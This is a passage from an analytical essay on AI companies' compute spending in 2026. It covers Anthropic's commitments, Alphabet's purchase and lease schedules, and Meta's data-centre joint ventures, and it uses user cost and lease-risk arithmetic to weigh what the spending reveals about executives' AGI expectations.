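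Anthropic scrambled to sign more compute deals with SpaceX, Google and others after demand for its coding and office tools took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Forlini reports that the SpaceX agreements, signed between May and October 2026, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its IPO filing, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It also bought $3.4 billion of power-generation equipment, Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*.

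The shortage raised Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than compute reserved for several years. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic used 58 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Amodei had told Patel that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the third it had an operating loss of $567 million, because it paid extra for late compute and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Underestimating demand can therefore reduce a lab's profit margin if the lab then buys compute at higher prices to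 cover the shortage.

The option to buy late also changes the threshold for ordering early. If a company could still profit from compute bought at the last minute for a higher price, ordering early saves it only the difference in price. Ordering a unit early is worthwhile when the chance of needing it exceeds the early price divided by the late price. If late compute costs one and a half times as much, the company should order early only the units it has more than a 67 percent chance of needing, however profitable those units would be. This favors a cautious first order whatever the company believes about AGI, as long as late compute is available.

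Anthropic's caution in February still looks defensible. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47 percent a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, slightly below the fivefold rate at which Amodei had said a company with a trillion-dollar compute bill would go bankrupt. If that growth continued, Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach roughly $460 billion in the last quarter of 2027.

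Anthropic's new commitments are about 13 times its current annualized revenue, but they need not be a bet on AGI, because the payments stretch over as much as two decades. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that the company's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. But Anthropic expects to pay only $69.8 billion of them in the year to September 2027. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, enough to make that year's payments twice with no revenue. Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue over the same year of $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it holds at the third-quarter pace. Another $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier getting financing, or can be canceled.

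Anthropic has committed to spend much more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many customers can cut their usage with little or no notice, and that signed future sales came to only about $10.8 billion in June. Buying this far beyond signed orders is weak evidence that Anthropic expects AGI soon, because about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. It would have few signed orders whatever it believed about AGI. It has also been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts they can't cancel, which suggests that it takes the risk of a slump seriously.

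### What the total implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter inferred the economic growth implied by the hyperscalers' total capex. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Occasionally a boom raises the AI sector's productivity. Companies respond by investing until the last unit of capital is expected to earn just enough to cover its yearly cost, which is depreciation plus the return investors require. This is the c/r rule applied to a whole industry.

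In the model, a company's ideal stock of AI capital depends on current productivity multiplied by the value of possible future booms. The return that investors require also affects the stock, but it cancels out when Wachter and Wachter compare the stock before and after a boom. They can therefore estimate the size of the boom without knowing how risky investors think AI is.

Their estimates of capex rise about sevenfold, from $155 billion in 2022 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. They find that a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity would justify this. Productivity can rise much less than capex because investment has to enlarge the stock of equipment as well as replace what wears out. For example, a company with $100 billion of equipment that loses 28 percent of its value a year has to spend $28 billion a year to maintain that stock. To increase it to $270 billion within a year, the company would have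 to spend $198 billion, about seven times as much.

On its own, this boom adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. That gives a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. Each boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by 2.7, so two more would make the sector about 20 times as productive as it was at the start. Across their scenarios, extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy from 8 to 39 percent. For the top scenario, which they call the singularity, their introduction gives a lower growth figure of about 40 points.

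The width of that range comes from the 50 percent figure, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from the capex data. The data couldn't easily have supplied it, because a large boom that has already happened and a higher chance of future booms both raise investment in their model. This is the same difficulty as separating a belief from a payoff. The same budgets fit both 5 and 58 points of growth, so an outsider would need other evidence to know which the executives expect.

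High total AI spending counts against the view that executives expect very little from AI. Wachter and Wachter contrast their results with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on which tasks AI could take over, that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If companies invest to maximize their value, they must expect much more than that. This expectation is consistent with both steady scaling and AGI by 2029.

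### Whether only AGI could justify the spending

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. At the time, OpenAI's ChatGPT was earning about $12 billion a year and developers were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centers. Cahn applied the argument to Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave, but not to Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly pursuing the adoption of existing AI. He also imagined two probabilities of AGI, one implied by capital spending and one by scientists' views, and said the gap between them was growing.

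Demand has since grown a lot. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 rose 82 percent from a year earlier at Google Cloud, 40 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 28 percent at AWS. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 but still has a near-term gap to fill, because most of that capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028. A company short of capacity has reason to build whether it expects AGI in 2028 or 2040.

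Cloud demand depends partly on AGI expectations, because AI labs are among the largest customers. Anthropic alone has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. If the labs ordered that capacity because they expect AGI, then part of the demand that seems to justify Google's spending depends on the same expectation. Anthropic's revenue from businesses already using its models pays for some of its commitments, but Anthropic made them on the assumption that this revenue will grow several times over.

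By July 2026 Cahn had softened his position. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), he wrote that AI coding had given the industry a clearer way to earn back its capex. To estimate the revenue required, he doubled the hyperscalers' expected 2026 data center capex of about $750 billion to allow for profit margins. This gives $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment, and about $3 trillion for everything built since ChatGPT launched. Over six years, a typical working life for servers, $3 trillion is $500 billion a year.

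Current AI revenue is well short of Cahn's requirement, but not hopelessly so. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Lightsource puts annual AI revenue at $37 billion for Microsoft and over $25 billion for AWS, though some of this is money the labs pay for compute. The three total at most about $130 billion, excluding OpenAI and Google, so AI revenue would have to grow somewhat less than fourfold to meet the requirement. Another trillion dollars of capex in 2027 would raise the requirement to more than $800 billion a year. A company could expect that much revenue under steady scaling if it thought AI would keep spreading quickly through ordinary businesses.

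Competition is another explanation for the spending. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, published by Cahn's own firm, Sequoia Capital, argues that someone who controlled the only AI company and knew AI would be as transformative as the internet would take their time, waiting for some revenue and improving their designs before building more. If competition is why companies are hurrying, the speed of the buildout is weaker evidence for AGI than Cahn's essay implies. Wachter and Wachter's estimate would also be weaker, since companies that fear losing ground to a rival may build data centers they expect to lose money on.

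Cahn's original claim is more convincing for the largest proposals. At Amodei's $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion to $3.75 trillion a year. If revenue has to be twice the cost of compute, as Anthropic's roughly was in the second quarter, those data centers would need to bring in $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year, or 10 to 15 percent of the world's wages. It is hard to see how AI could earn that without doing a large share of human work. But a company that announces such a plan hasn't yet paid for it, and it can cancel the later stages if demand disappoints.

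## When companies buy: now, later, or ordered years ahead

The timing of a company's AI spending could be better evidence of its AGI expectations than the amount, which fits many timelines. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so a company that doesn't expect to need chips until 2030 has a good reason not to buy them in 2026. A company that does buy them in 2026 may expect to need them sooner, though it could have other reasons.

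### What it costs to hold a chip for a year

Economists call the yearly cost of holding an asset its user cost:

user cost = price × (financing rate + wear + yearly fall in price)

The financing rate is the interest on borrowed money or the return shareholders require. Wear covers chips that fail or degrade. The last term is the drop in the market price of an equally good chip as newer ones come out. Wachter and Wachter's model uses the same quantity, with wear and the price drop combined.

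Suppose a chip costs 100, financing costs 10 percent a year, and over that year the chip loses 5 percent of its value to wear and 30 percent to falling prices. A company that buys now owes 110 a year later and owns a chip worth 65, a net cost of 45. A company that waits a year can buy an equivalent chip for 65 and be in the same position from then on. Buying now was therefore the right choice if customers paid more than 45, after electricity and other running costs, to use the chip during that year, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

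The purchase becomes informative when customers pay less than that. If they will pay only 25, buying now loses 20 compared with waiting. A company might still buy if it thinks demand could jump within the year and leave the chip worth 120 instead of 65. The jump would gain it 55, so buying now breaks even if the probability of a jump is 20/55, or 36 percent. If customers will pay 35, the break-even probability is 18 percent. But an ordinary chip shortage, unrelated to AGI, would also push up the price, and a company that foresaw one would buy early for the same reason.

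### How fast chips lose value

Epoch AI estimates the price fall by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year after inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Lenders charge interest in ordinary dollars, and in those terms growth was 45 percent a year, so the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 31 percent a year. This makes the 30 percent in the example realistic.

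Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With the other rates in the example unchanged, holding a chip priced at 100 would cost about 21 a year in the slow period and about 65 in the fast one. A company that buys just before a new generation arrives therefore pays a lot for the extra months of use, if it can get the new chips when they come out.

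In 2026 companies often couldn't get enough AI chips, and rents rose. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks rents for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It draws on a survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. H100 rents rose almost 40 percent over six months, although most observers had expected them to collapse as Blackwell chips arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

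Later measures point the same way, although they track different things. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) surveys posted on-demand prices at 75 providers. IntuitionLabs compared providers' own price lists in August and October 2026.

| Rental price per chip per hour | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Chips released since 2024, on-demand median (Sarı) | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
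| Chips released 2020–2023, including the H100, on-demand median (Sarı) | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips, on-demand median (Sarı) | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |
| H100 on Runpod's secure cloud, list price (IntuitionLabs) | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) |

The medians can move when providers join or leave the survey, so the rise for the newest chips may partly reflect changes in the mix of providers. Listed prices are also higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

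Rents like these cover the cost of holding a chip. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and holding one for a year costs about $12,000 at the 46 percent rate from the example with a 31 percent price fall. A year's rent at $1.70 an hour is about $14,900, which leaves less than $3,000 for the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity. At $2.74 an hour, the rent is $24,000, leaving about $12,000. Someone who could still get H100s near the 2025 price would therefore have had a strong reason to buy them in 2026, even without considering AGI.

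AI labs' beliefs about AGI still affect chip rental prices, as they affect cloud demand overall. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to people using coding agents and generating images and video, but it also mentions money raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller labs. The firm helps labs find chips to rent and sells price data, so it has a commercial interest in a busy market.

Rising prices can also make companies buy early. If a company expects a chip's price to rise by 10 percent over the year, the last term of the formula turns negative and the user cost falls from 45 to 5. SemiAnalysis describes rental companies rushing to secure hardware before it became more expensive, which tightened supply and raised prices further. Some other operators delayed or abandoned projects because higher memory prices had led server makers to raise their own prices, and the returns no longer looked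 good enough. Both groups were responding to server prices, and neither response shows what they thought about AGI.

### When waiting gets the job done sooner

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) analyzed a version of this problem for their own computing. They asked whether a scientist with a fixed budget should start a long calculation now or wait and buy a faster computer later. They assumed that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months, a form of Moore's law.

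Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. If the scientist waits s months, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after:

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting delays the start of the job but shortens the run. Speed doubles every 18 months, which is growth of about 3.9 percent a month (ln 2/18), so waiting one more month shortens a run of N months by about N/26 months. For a 20-month job, a month's wait saves only about three weeks, so the scientist should start now. For a 40-month job, it saves about a month and a half, so the scientist should hold off.

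Setting the derivative of T to zero gives the best wait:

s* = 26 × ln(N/26)

Waiting helps only when N is above 26, and after the best wait the run always takes 26 months. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today finishes soonest if it starts a year from now. It will then be done in month 38, more than three months ahead of a run started immediately.

AI hardware has improved a little more slowly than the astronomers assumed. At Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year, the threshold is about 30 months. Labs train their models in months, so by this rule they should start now. Better algorithms would shorten the threshold, since they also make later runs faster. If they tripled every year what a given chip could do, on top of the hardware gains, the threshold would fall to eight months.

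The rule also assumes a single job that earns nothing until it is finished. A cloud company sells computing power every month, and a customer who needs an answer in 2026 won't pay for it in 2028. Waiting a year forfeits a year of sales, so user cost is the better guide. Jassy made this point about Amazon's budget in October. Fitzgerald quotes him telling investors that spreading the capital spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in".

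Competition weakens the case for waiting even for a single large job. In the 41.2-month example, the scientist who waits a year finishes first but is behind until the 32nd month. If the work is training a series of AI models, the lab that started immediately can release products and win customers for most of that time. *Simulations* (2012), a critical look at computer modeling, makes the same calculation and observes that scientists often ignore it because setting a record impresses their peers, even though someone soon breaks it. AI labs have similar reasons to want the best model this year, and they also have customers and investors to impress.

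Finally, the scientist can always buy the faster computer later, but an AI company may not be able to. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on the second-quarter call that the company was still "supply-constrained", according to AllMind's transcript. A company that waits for better prices may lose its place in the queue for chips or electricity.

The waiting calculation still rules out buying chips early to stockpile them for AGI. If a company expects AGI in 2036 and performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, the same money will buy about 54 times as much computing power in 2036 as in 2026. The trend may not last that long, and *Simulations* warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. But even at half that growth rate, buying chips in 2026 would be a very poor way to prepare. Whatever such a company buys now has to earn back its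 cost from customers in the next few years.

A company that expects AGI in 2028 would get only about 2.2 times as much computing power per dollar by waiting two years, and it might then be unable to get enough chips. It could sensibly hold more chips than its customers need, so a large stock of idle, working chips would be good evidence that a company expects AGI soon. Alphabet and its rivals instead say that customers are waiting for capacity.

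Alphabet reported $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June 2026, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier (Alphabet (2026)). These are mostly data centers under construction and servers awaiting installation, and Alphabet says months or years can pass between purchase and use. The assets cost money to hold and earn nothing in the meantime, but a company building for ordinary cloud customers would have them too.

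### What delivery dates imply

Companies can also order now for delivery in, say, 2029. This reserves a place in the queue and delays most of the payment, which avoids some of the costs of buying early. The delivery dates might seem to show when a company expects to need the computing power.

Alphabet's purchase commitments reached $811.0 billion at the end of June 2026, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). By the end of September they were $924.4 billion. Alphabet had also promised $152 billion for leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) attributes $130.5 billion of this to leases for data centers and energy, up from $85.2 billion for leases in June.

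The June filing gives some dates:

| Commitment, end of June 2026 | Amount | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments due within a year | $200.7 billion | By mid-2027 |
| Remaining purchase commitments | $610.3 billion | Supply agreements mostly through 2030, energy contracts as late as 2054 |
| Leases not yet begun | $85.2 billion | Start between 2026 and 2031 |
| One short-term lease | $5.8 billion | Starts in the third quarter of 2026 |

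About 25 percent of Alphabet's purchase commitments were due in the first year, only slightly more than the 22 percent that would have been due if they were spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. Even if the remaining $610.3 billion were all due by the end of 2030, it would come to about $174 billion a year, less than the $200 billion or so that Alphabet expects to spend on capex in 2026. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts expected capex for 2027 at $300 billion. Most of the growth in later years must therefore come from orders that Alphabet hasn't yet placed.

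This schedule fits steady scaling. It is only weak evidence against a short expectation, because a company that expects AGI in 2028 would also want computing power in 2029 and 2030, probably even more of it. Such a company would prefer earlier deliveries, but suppliers may have had none to offer. Any company's orders also shrink in later years because it hasn't yet ordered everything it will need. Outsiders should therefore assign the delivery dates a likelihood ratio close to one.

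Long-dated orders are better evidence that a company doesn't expect a slump. Alphabet's energy contracts last from two to 26 years, generally require it to pay for a minimum quantity of power even if it doesn't use it, and carry substantial termination fees. A company that thought AI demand might collapse in 2028 would try to avoid such contracts or insist on terms that made them easy to cancel.

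The sudden growth of the commitments is harder to explain away. They rose by roughly $600 billion from the end of March to the end of September, while signed customer orders rose by only about $106 billion, from the $462 billion that Google Cloud reported in spring to $567.7 billion for Alphabet as a whole. Commitments and orders aren't directly comparable, because commitments are costs, orders are revenue, and Alphabet also uses chips for its own products. Still, Alphabet is ordering for customers it doesn't yet have, which a company that expects AGI soon would be more likely to do.

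Several other explanations weaken that evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for some types of memory in the first quarter were four to five times those of a year earlier, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more components. Rising prices also give companies a reason to lock in supply for several years. Some of the chips are for resale. Wachter and Wachter note that Alphabet has agreed to supply multiple gigawatts of its own AI chips to outside customers, with most of the revenue due in 2027. I'd expect a company that foresaw only strong growth in cloud demand to have signed many of the same contracts.

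The kind of contract also matters. Alphabet says its long-term supply agreements secure "future production capacity", so it can order early without choosing today the chips it will install in 2030. This keeps much of the benefit of waiting. Rijo reports that Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centers and power equipment if those companies can't pay. Under the June terms, Alphabet could take over a defaulting company's lease, sublet the space, or in some cases pay a fee to end its obligation. Defaults are most likely in a slump, so the guarantees are a poor way to reserve computing power for AGI.

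Microsoft's future leases have also grown. Wachter and Wachter report that leases it had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026. They start between Microsoft's 2026 and 2031 fiscal years, the last of which ends in June 2031. If most of the space opens by mid-2028, the leases suit a short expectation better than if most of it opens in 2030, but both patterns fit the published range. (How long the leases last is a separate question.)

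Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Texas and Louisiana that should cost $41 billion in total. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Someone who expects AGI within three years of December 2026 would see the Louisiana site open in the third year. But Meta may have chosen the earliest date available, since some sites take more than three years to reach a gigawatt.

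### Paying extra for speed

A company that wants computing power sooner can often pay extra to get it. The user cost formula gives the most extra an ordinary buyer would pay. If a chip costs 45 to hold for a year and customers will pay 60 to use it, getting it a year early is worth up to 15. A company that pays a premium of 10 could hold any belief about AGI, but one that pays 30 must expect some other benefit, such as a lead over a rival or a large jump in the chip's value.

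Generating power from gas on site, as OpenAI planned to do at Abilene, avoids the wait for a grid connection. SemiAnalysis reports that the surge in AI demand has raised the price of gas turbines.

Even expensive temporary power costs much less than leaving a finished data center idle. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At full power, it would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. If power from turbines cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than power from the grid, the premium would be about $440 million a year. Leaving the site idle would cost $3.8 billion a year in financing alone, at 10 percent. Idling would be cheaper only if the premium exceeded about $430 per megawatt-hour.

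A company could save part of that $3.8 billion by waiting to buy the chips until the grid connection arrived, but it would lose a year of rent from customers. Anthropic's agreement with Nscale is worth about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, so the lost rent could be far larger than the cost of the turbines. Temporary power therefore makes sense for a company with customers waiting, whether it expects AGI soon or much later, so using it is little evidence of which it expects.

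Companies also pay more to rent chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis reports that in March 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per Nvidia B200 chip on Amazon's spot market. In October, Amazon's on-demand price for an H100 was $6.88 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. That is about two and a half times the $2.74 in the transaction index. Part of the difference pays for Amazon's other services and for the right to stop renting at any time.

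Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, the largest documented purchase of this kind among the labs. Its revenue that quarter exceeded its total compute costs, so demand from existing customers can explain why it paid the premium.

Alphabet has paid for speed in two ways. In March it bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion, saying the purchase would speed up its data center and energy projects. In June it signed the $5.8 billion short-term lease for capacity that would start the next quarter. Accountants recorded $2.2 billion of the Intersect price as goodwill, the amount paid above the value of identifiable assets. Only part of that goodwill is a premium for speed, because it also covers Intersect's staff and the projects it might develop later.

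Companies don't always choose to change the timing of their spending, however, as Microsoft's late deliveries showed. In July, Alphabet raised its spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. PYMNTS's *Google Pushes Future Spending Commitments to $811 Billion* (2026) reports that management attributed the increase to faster deployment of computing capacity and described capacity rented from other companies as a temporary supplement. So the higher forecast doesn't necessarily mean that Alphabet had become more confident about AI.

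An outsider can treat a delivery date as the buyer's choice only after learning whether the supplier offered an earlier date, what that date would have cost, and whether customers had already paid for the capacity. xAI's first Colossus site comes closer to revealing a company's AGI expectations than the cloud companies' purchases do, because xAI rushed to build it to train its own models and couldn't count on waiting customers to repay the cost of hurrying. But xAI was also trying to catch up with established labs, and a late entrant would have hurried even if it thought AGI was decades away.

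## Owning or leasing, and how long the assets last

A company can get the same computing power on the same date by building a data center, leasing one, or paying a smaller cloud company to run the servers. These options differ in who loses money if the data center is worth less than expected and who gains if it is worth more. The choice therefore depends on what a company thinks its equipment will be worth in five or ten years, which is a separate question from when it expects AGI.

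### Who holds the risk

A company that owns its data center bears all the risk that it will stop needing it. A company with a long lease owes rent until the lease ends, even if it no longer needs the building, and the landlord bears the risk after that. A company with a short lease and a right to renew can leave after a few years or stay. A company that buys capacity from a smaller provider such as CoreWeave can stop when the contract ends, and the provider is left with the building and the chips.

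Suppose a data center will be useful for 16 years, and owning it costs the equivalent of $0.8 billion a year, the same as the rent everyone expects. After four years, the market rent rises to $1.2 billion a year if compute is scarce or falls to $0.3 billion if demand collapses, and then stays at that level. The table shows the company's gain or loss from owning over the remaining 12 years, compared with paying the market rent each year. It ignores interest.

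| Arrangement | Compute is scarce | Rent stays at $0.8 billion | Demand collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the data center | +$4.8 billion | 0 | −$6.0 billion |
| 16-year lease at $0.8 billion a year | +$4.8 billion | 0 | −$6.0 billion |
| 10-year lease at $0.8 billion a year | +$2.4 billion | 0 | −$3.0 billion |
| Four-year lease, renewable at $0.8 billion a year | +$4.8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Four-year lease or cloud contract, renewable only at the market rent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

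The owner and the tenant with the 16-year lease are in the same position because both have fixed their costs for the building's whole life. The tenant who can renew at $0.8 billion does best because it can stay if compute is scarce and leave if demand collapses. Landlords will want something in return for that option, such as a higher rent or a guarantee.

Owning beats the four-year lease with no fixed renewal rent if scarcity is more than 1.25 times as likely as collapse, because owning comes out $4.8 billion ahead of leasing in scarcity and $6.0 billion behind in a collapse. An executive who expects AGI by 2029 but gives scarcity and collapse a 30 percent chance each should lease, because owning would do $0.36 billion worse on average. Another executive thinks AGI is 15 years away but expects strong demand from ordinary cloud customers, and gives scarcity 40 percent and collapse 20 percent.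 Owning would do $0.72 billion better on average, so the executive with the later AGI date should buy.

AGI could make chips more valuable or less. If AI could do skilled work, a chip might earn as much as the workers it replaced, and compute could stay scarce for years. But AI might also find ways to do the same work on far fewer chips, or customers might adopt it too slowly to fill the data centers companies had built. Whether a company owns or leases is therefore a much better sign of whether it expects a boom or fears a bust than of when it expects AGI.

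Owners of compute were already benefiting from scarcity in 2026. Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". A tenant whose lease expired in such a market would have faced a higher rent. But strong demand for today's AI products can produce that premium, so an executive could want to own data centers without expecting AGI soon.

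### Buying from a smaller cloud provider

Contracts with smaller cloud providers, which pay for the chips themselves, shift the most risk on paper. Wachter and Wachter cite CoreWeave's annual report, which says that its contracts don't meet the accounting definition of a lease and that the company treats them as sales of a service. CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda and xAI together spent about $17 billion on capex in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, amounts that Wachter and Wachter leave out of their hyperscaler totals.

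Leasing shifts much of the risk from the buyer to the provider only if the contract ends well before the chips wear out. Anthropic's deal with Nscale lasts six years, which is also the working life that Alphabet assumes for its servers. If the chips are nearly worthless after six years, Anthropic will have paid for almost their whole useful life, and Nscale's main remaining asset will be the building. If demand for Anthropic's models collapses after two years, Anthropic will still owe four more years of payments.

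Meta's contracts also reach several years ahead. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, Meta reports $237.7 billion of commitments it can't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for its own servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware. About 62 percent falls due after 2027. A company that bought cloud capacity so that it could leave quickly would have signed shorter contracts.

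One of Meta's cloud agreements gives it even more of the risk. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity over five years, but will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to other customers. If demand collapses, Meta has to pay. If compute is scarce, the provider can probably find another buyer, perhaps at a higher price, but Meta doesn't get the gain that an owner would. A company that expected a slump seems to have little reason to sign this, but one that expected demand to stay strong might, even if it didn't expect AGI, since it would probably never have to pay the full amount.

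### Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas

Meta combines part-ownership and leasing in two joint projects. In October 2025, it announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana (Meta, 2025). In July 2026, it announced the same split with funds managed by BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Meta keeps 20 percent of each project and rents the whole campus. The projects' costs cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not servers.

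| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Meta's 20 percent share | $5.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Cash Meta received when the deal closed | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Start of leases | 2029 | 2028 |
| First lease term | Four years | Four years |
| Longest total lease, with renewals | 20 years | 20 years |
| Initial guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

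A four-year first term is unusually short, since the largest data center tenants typically sign for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a commercial property news site. Bisnow reports that Meta's leaders value the option to leave because they don't know how much computing power they will need for AI training in the long run. This is a rare public sign of doubt from Meta, whose chief executive describes the Texas campus as infrastructure for superintelligence.

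In exchange for the option, Meta gives a residual-value guarantee, a promise to cover a shortfall in the property's value. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it during the first 16 years, and certain other conditions hold, it owes up to the difference between the campus's market value and an agreed threshold that falls over time. In the earlier example, a tenant who left after four years might have guaranteed a value of $9.6 billion, what the building would be worth at the expected rent. If a collapse cut the building's value to $3.6 billion, the tenant would owe $6.0 billion, the same amount an owner would have lost.

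The Louisiana figures are similar. Meta (2026) reports about $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $24 billion and the campus is worth only $10 billion. It could owe $14 billion on top of the rent, for a total of about $26 billion for four years' use of a campus that cost $27 billion to build. It would also have lost money on its 20 percent stake. Meta puts its maximum loss on the project at $46 billion, including the rent, the stake, its remaining share of the building costs and the full guarantee. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

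If Meta leaves in 2033 because its own AI products have failed, but other companies still want data centers, the campus might be worth more than the threshold, and Meta would then owe nothing. So the lease protects Meta if it needs less compute than its rivals do, but gives it little protection if the whole industry needs less. Even the first kind of protection is worth less than it seems, because an owner in the same situation could sell the campus or rent it out.

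How much Meta gains from a boom depends on the rent it would pay after renewing. If the contracts fix that rent in advance, Meta can keep both campuses cheaply for up to 20 years while market rents rise. If the rent follows the market, the gain goes to the owners, with 20 percent going to Meta. Neither announcement includes the renewal rents, which matter more than the length of the first term for judging Meta's expectations.

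The structure makes more sense as a way to raise money. Meta's guarantee led lenders to compete hard to fund the Louisiana campus, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The initial thresholds slightly exceed each project's debt, at $28 billion against $26 billion in Louisiana and $13 billion against $12.5 billion in Texas. Lenders could therefore treat the loans as partly Meta's, although the debt doesn't appear on Meta's books. The short first term also keeps the reported commitment small. At the same yearly rent, a fixed 20-year lease on the Louisiana campus would have committed Meta to about $62 billion instead of $12.3 billion.

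Meta had reason to want the money. It spent $31.1 billion on capex in the second quarter of 2026 and had only $784 million of free cash flow. The two partners' 80 percent shares come to about $33 billion, nearly a quarter of Meta's 2026 capex budget. But Meta didn't urgently need the money, since it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities.

Meta had also started building both campuses before the partners arrived. It contributed land and half-finished construction to each venture and received cash back. The decision to build is therefore separate evidence from the decision to share ownership. Building is evidence of Meta's beliefs about AI demand, while selling 80 percent mainly reflects the cost of borrowing and the appeal of keeping debt off its books.

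The renewal dates fit a short AGI expectation quite well, but they are weak evidence of one. By the first renewal decisions, in 2032 and 2033, an executive who expects AGI by 2029 would know whether it had arrived and whether it was earning money. But an executive who expected AGI in 2040 would also like to review a $27 billion campus every four years. Meta also accepts long terms elsewhere. Its leases that have not yet begun last from just over one year to 30 years, and a 30-year lease commits a tenant for about as long as owning a building would.

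### Servers or buildings

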